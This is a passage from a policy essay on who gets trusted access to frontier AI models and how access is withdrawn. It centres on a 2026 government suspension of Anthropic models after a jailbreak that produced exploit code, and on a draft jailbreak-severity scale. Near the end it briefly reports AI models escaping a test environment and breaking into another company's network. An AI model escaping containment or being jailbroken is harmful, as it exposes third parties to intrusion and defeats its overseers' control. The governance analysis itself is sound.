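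Having outside researchers work on the company's own premises and machines, as bank examiners do, would resolve much of the security objection. It does less to reduce their dependence on the company, which can still decide not to renew the arrangement. It also suits a team of six better than hundreds of researchers at dozens of organisations. For most safety groups, a more realistic form of parity might be early access through a monitored API, keeping the safeguards that are most dangerous to remove unless a group's project requires removing them.

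### The developer's own staff

The 2024 matrix leaves out the developer's own staff, who have the earliest access. Employment alone doesn't settle how far to trust them, because their needs vary a lot. A researcher who tests a model for biological risks has to see answers that the sales team has no reason to see. An engineer who can copy the weights is a bigger risk than either if a foreign government recruits or blackmails that engineer.

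Anthropic already advises customers approved for several cyber tiers to treat each as a privileged form of access, give the highest one only to the small group whose work the lower tier still blocks, and give most employees none. A developer could apply the same rule to its own staff, with separate permissions for querying an unreleased model, switching off its safeguards, retraining it and handling the weights. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) proposed something similar in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a paper from the evaluation group Apollo Research. They want companies to write internal usage policies for their most capable systems and to share key information about internal use with governments.

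Tiers inside a company also have drawbacks. If only a few employees can use a new model, fewer people will notice when it behaves strangely, and research will slow down. Reporting avoids this problem because the company tells someone outside about the risks but stays free to decide who uses the model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, took this approach by requiring large developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Such a summary can alert the state to a danger, but it needn't show which employees had access.

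Governments may also have their own views on which staff to trust. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees.

### Who gets left out

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited more than three months after the announcement of access to Mythos before it could use the model. ENISA is a public body that helps EU countries defend their networks, so there was little doubt about its intentions or its need. Its security may have required checks, and legal or diplomatic obstacles may have contributed to the delay. If open models are only about six months behind in cybersecurity, three months is a large share of the head start that restricted access gives defenders.

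RUSI warns that countries that can't count on American models have more reason to build their own or adopt open ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If enough defenders move to open models, trusted access programmes will reach fewer of the people they are meant for, and developers of open models will gain customers. But some of these national projects began before the restrictions of 2026, so trusted access can't be the only cause.

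A new penetration-testing firm can't show that it has been registered for a year, and an independent tester can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access at all. Some of these smaller testers probably find flaws that large firms miss, but if Anthropic relaxed the conditions, it would have to accept applicants it knows less about.

### How much to publish

In her commentary, Hurel asks who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for those who are excluded. Anthropic decides applications for two tiers of its Cyber Verification Program itself and reviews those for the third with the US government. It publishes what evidence it wants from applicants. Those it turns down can apply again after seven days, but the company describes no appeal to anyone else, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI publishes the broad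 factors it considers. Outsiders can't see any criteria for the government's partners.

There are reasons to keep some of this secret. A criminal group could use a published list to qualify by registering a company, waiting a year and hiring two certified testers. A government that revealed its capability threshold might also tell rival states which abilities it considers most dangerous, and perhaps how well it can measure them. A generous right to reapply also lets a dishonest applicant learn from each refusal which documents fail.

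These reasons apply much more to some criteria than to others. An accreditation from an outside body or a physical login key is hard to fake even when everyone knows that a company asks for it, but users who know which patterns of use trigger a misuse alert can avoid them. A company could therefore publish what it requires of applicants and tell them which requirement they failed, while keeping its detection methods secret.

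Hurel accepts that some material will stay classified. She wants companies and governments to first publish what triggers a review and what a trusted designation requires, and leave formal standards for later. Publishing these criteria seems most urgent for the government's list. Being a trusted partner may be worth a lot of money, as she notes, and if the criteria are secret, a company left off the list can't tell whether it failed a security test or lacked the right connections.

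## Rules for granting and withdrawing access

A company that publishes its criteria for trusted users can still change them when they become inconvenient. Kembery and Reed therefore want companies to make public commitments before a difficult case comes up. They expect that a company is more likely to follow a rule it has announced. Governments could also see how well self-regulation is working, and people who depend on a kind of access would know what to expect.

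### Promising a procedure or an outcome

A company can commit to a procedure, such as testing a model with fine-tuning before offering fine-tuning to customers, or naming the person who will decide. It can also commit to an outcome, such as withdrawing a model that fails the test. Most of Kembery and Reed's proposals are procedural, though they also suggest that companies promise to release nothing without a clear safety case, which is close to committing to an outcome.

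A company can promise a procedure more easily than an outcome, because it doesn't need to know what its tests will find. Outsiders can also check more easily whether the company followed it. But a company can follow every step and still make a bad decision. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to review about once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, but the reviewer doesn't judge the outcomes.

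A little evidence suggests that precise promises help with compliance. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late. The policy set a three-month interval, so the breach was easy to identify. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, partly because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also relaxed a target that the company had just missed. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Its board must approve changes, and the company logs them publicly, so outsiders can at least see which promises it has dropped.

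### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The table compares Version 2.2 (2025), the last version before the rewrite, with Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest in November.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted users | Anthropic must set criteria for sharing a model with reduced safeguards and show that other controls give equivalent assurance | Anthropic lists access controls for trusted users among its protections, with no requirement to set criteria |
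| Fine-tuning products | Anthropic filters the training data and checks that the model's safety training still works | No specific rule |
| Safeguards that fall short | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model if those are not enough | No rule on withdrawal |
| Emergencies | Anthropic prepares and rehearses procedures, including for restricting access | No counterpart |
| Who decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | The same two people, but the board and an outside trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the risks from other developers' models |
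| Regular publications | Summaries of its safety reports when it releases a model | A report on the risks of its models every three to six months |

Anthropic's old rule on withdrawing access was close to the roll-back procedure that Kembery and Reed wanted. Anthropic already had this rule in October 2024, a month before their paper, which further weakens their complaint about missing procedures as it applies to Anthropic.

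The rule applied when a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic couldn't put in place immediately. Anthropic would first try quicker measures, such as blocking some answers or sending questions in one field to a weaker model. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose the one that disrupted customers least. If none was safe enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one and restore the original once its safeguards met the standard. Anthropic expected withdrawals to be rare.

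The rule still lacked much of what Kembery and Reed asked for. It didn't distinguish between groups of users or promise them any notice, and it depended on Anthropic's own judgement that the model was dangerous. Version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, although Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

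Anthropic probably removed these rules in the February rewrite, since none of its change notes for versions 3.1 to 3.4 mentions them. The company has since done much of what they required. It publishes conditions for its cyber tiers, and it sends some of Fable's queries to a weaker model. But these arrangements are in help pages and product announcements, which Anthropic can presumably change without asking its board.

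In version 3.4, Anthropic makes a weaker promise about its protections. If it describes a protection in a risk report, it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. A trusted user can therefore expect an explanation if the controls change, though it may come months later.

Version 3.4 covers the developer's own staff, a group missing from the 2024 matrix. For models that could fully automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt internal controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from bypassing the rules on use, but it doesn't commit to following this recommendation alone. OpenAI announced a more immediate procedure in November 2026, when it began to require a review as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

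### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest withdrawal of access in 2026 began with a government order. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

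The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so the government could have repeated the test.

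Other accounts suggest that the bypass was not the only issue. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributes the order to concerns that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted the administration's requests to pull Fable voluntarily. If either account is right, the company couldn't have resolved the dispute just by fixing the bypass.

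The legal basis was also new. Governments use export controls to restrict transfers of sensitive technology, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended them to the use of a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and reports doubts that the government can dictate who uses AI systems.

Security teams lost access to the model along with everyone else. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

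On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its other partners, including those abroad.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

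Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users too. The company separately promised the government early access to important new models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for its research.

### What a written procedure could have changed

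No company policy could have overridden the order, but a roll-back plan might have reduced the number of people who lost access. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Kembery and Reed's four user groups wouldn't have solved this, because they aren't based on nationality.

A company could keep a list of critical organisations whose users it has already checked, such as federal agencies and power companies, and plan to cut them off last. The government accepted a list of this kind two weeks into the suspension. It might not have accepted one on the first night, but Anthropic would have had a list ready to propose. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Checking every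 user would be costly and intrusive for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so limiting checks to critical organisations seems more reasonable.

A plan could also have told customers which model they would get instead. Anthropic's older models still worked, but customers had to switch to them on a Friday evening without warning. If a company names the fallback model in advance, customers can test their products on it and set their software to switch automatically. This would help in any sudden withdrawal, whoever orders it.

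Agreed criteria for the decision might have helped even more, since Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic argued in its statement that a standard of withdrawing models over such a narrow finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to every developer.

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for such bypasses, usually called jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

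- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different attacks it works for;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same things. But the draft doesn't set a score at which a company would withdraw a model. Even for the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises only to immediately start putting preliminary protections in place. A government that wants a model withdrawn would still have to choose its own threshold.

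Anthropic has not put any of this into its safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect eight days after the government lifted the controls, and none of the five changes listed in its change log concerns withdrawing access.

The government also lacked a published procedure. In a letter of 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators asked the administration for one (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked what criteria it would use to impose, narrow and lift restrictions, and how it would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a company can fix and an unacceptable capability. They also asked how much notice companies would get, whether they could submit technical evidence, how long decisions would take and how a company could appeal. Kembery and Reed ask much the same of companies, for much the same reason. The senators argued that customers who can't predict whether they will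 keep access to a model will avoid building on it and may choose a Chinese one.

The senators' evidence for this is mixed. They note that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but investors may have had other reasons to buy. They also cite a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. That company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help. The refusals came from the models' safeguards, so better rules on suspension wouldn't have prevented them.

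### Can anyone write the rules in time?

In version 3.4, Anthropic says it now specifies less in advance because AI is developing too quickly for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will identify a danger or which protections will be enough. It found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make.

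Kembery and Reed's proposal includes significance levels that test results would have to meet. Fixing these levels in advance is a serious problem, because a company may find a year later that the test is too easy or measures the wrong thing. Anthropic had already stopped specifying its evaluations in advance in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed so often.

Rules about people and process don't become outdated as quickly as the details of tests. A company doesn't need to predict a model's abilities to state who can suspend access, how much notice customers get when there's no emergency, which groups lose access last, or how a user can appeal. Anthropic's cyber tiers are an example of detailed rules that a company can write now and revise later. A company could put the lasting rules in its safety framework and the test details in a document that it updates more often.

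Anthropic's other reason for the rewrite was competition. If one careful company pauses while others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The company therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Competition is a good reason to be cautious about promising outcomes, since a company that withholds a model may lose customers to a less careful rival and barely reduce the overall risk. It is a much weaker reason to avoid promising a procedure, because publishing an appeals process or a list of fallback models would take some staff time but is unlikely to make Anthropic fall behind.

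*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sides slightly with Anthropic. GovAI thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It values the new reports, though they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose, and it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But this kind of honesty leaves Anthropic without a rule on withdrawing access, so governments can no longer compare its conduct with one, and they lose some of the evidence about self-regulation that Kembery and Reed hoped for.

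### Company policy or public law

A more basic objection is that AI companies shouldn't be making these rules. Their decisions affect people who never agreed to them, such as a hospital's patients if attackers get a hacking tool before the hospital's security team does. Companies also profit from the access they grant. In their companion paper, Kembery and his co-authors raised similar doubts about incentives. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in version 3.4 that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

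The June suspension shows that a government would not necessarily do better. The administration acted without published criteria, gave the company no details in writing and negotiated the outcome in private. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite optimal. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". Their constituents lost the model too, but the lawmakers had no vote in the decision.

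These are arguments for a law with published criteria and a right of appeal, which Anthropic and the senators both want. During the suspension, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic would also benefit from such a law, which would bind its competitors and protect it from another sudden order.

Existing law covers little about how companies grant and withdraw access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on internal use and to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's rules on access concern regulators and outside evaluators. Neither specifies which customers may use a dangerous model or how a company should withdraw their access.

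SB 53 could make pre-commitments more reliable, because a company that breaks a promise in its published framework may also be breaking the law. This legal risk also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic notes that where requirements such as SB 53's differ from its own policy, it deals with them in separate documents, so a rule on trusted users in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* might not be legally binding.

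Kembery and Reed warned that weak company policies could reduce support for legislation and that opaque ones might provoke unnecessary laws. By August 2026, support for legislation hadn't obviously fallen in Washington. The senators called for a statute even though the main developers had published frameworks for years. But it took an 18-day shutdown to prompt their letter, and they might have called for a statute sooner if the frameworks had not existed.

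In the meantime, a company policy can help prepare for a law. Legislators will have to decide how much notice a company should give, what evidence justifies an emergency suspension and who hears an appeal. They could decide better if several companies had already tried different rules and published the results. Companies are also better placed to settle details that change often, such as which login methods are secure enough. But only a law can require a government to give its reasons before it withdraws access to a model, or stop a company from deleting a rule that has become inconvenient.
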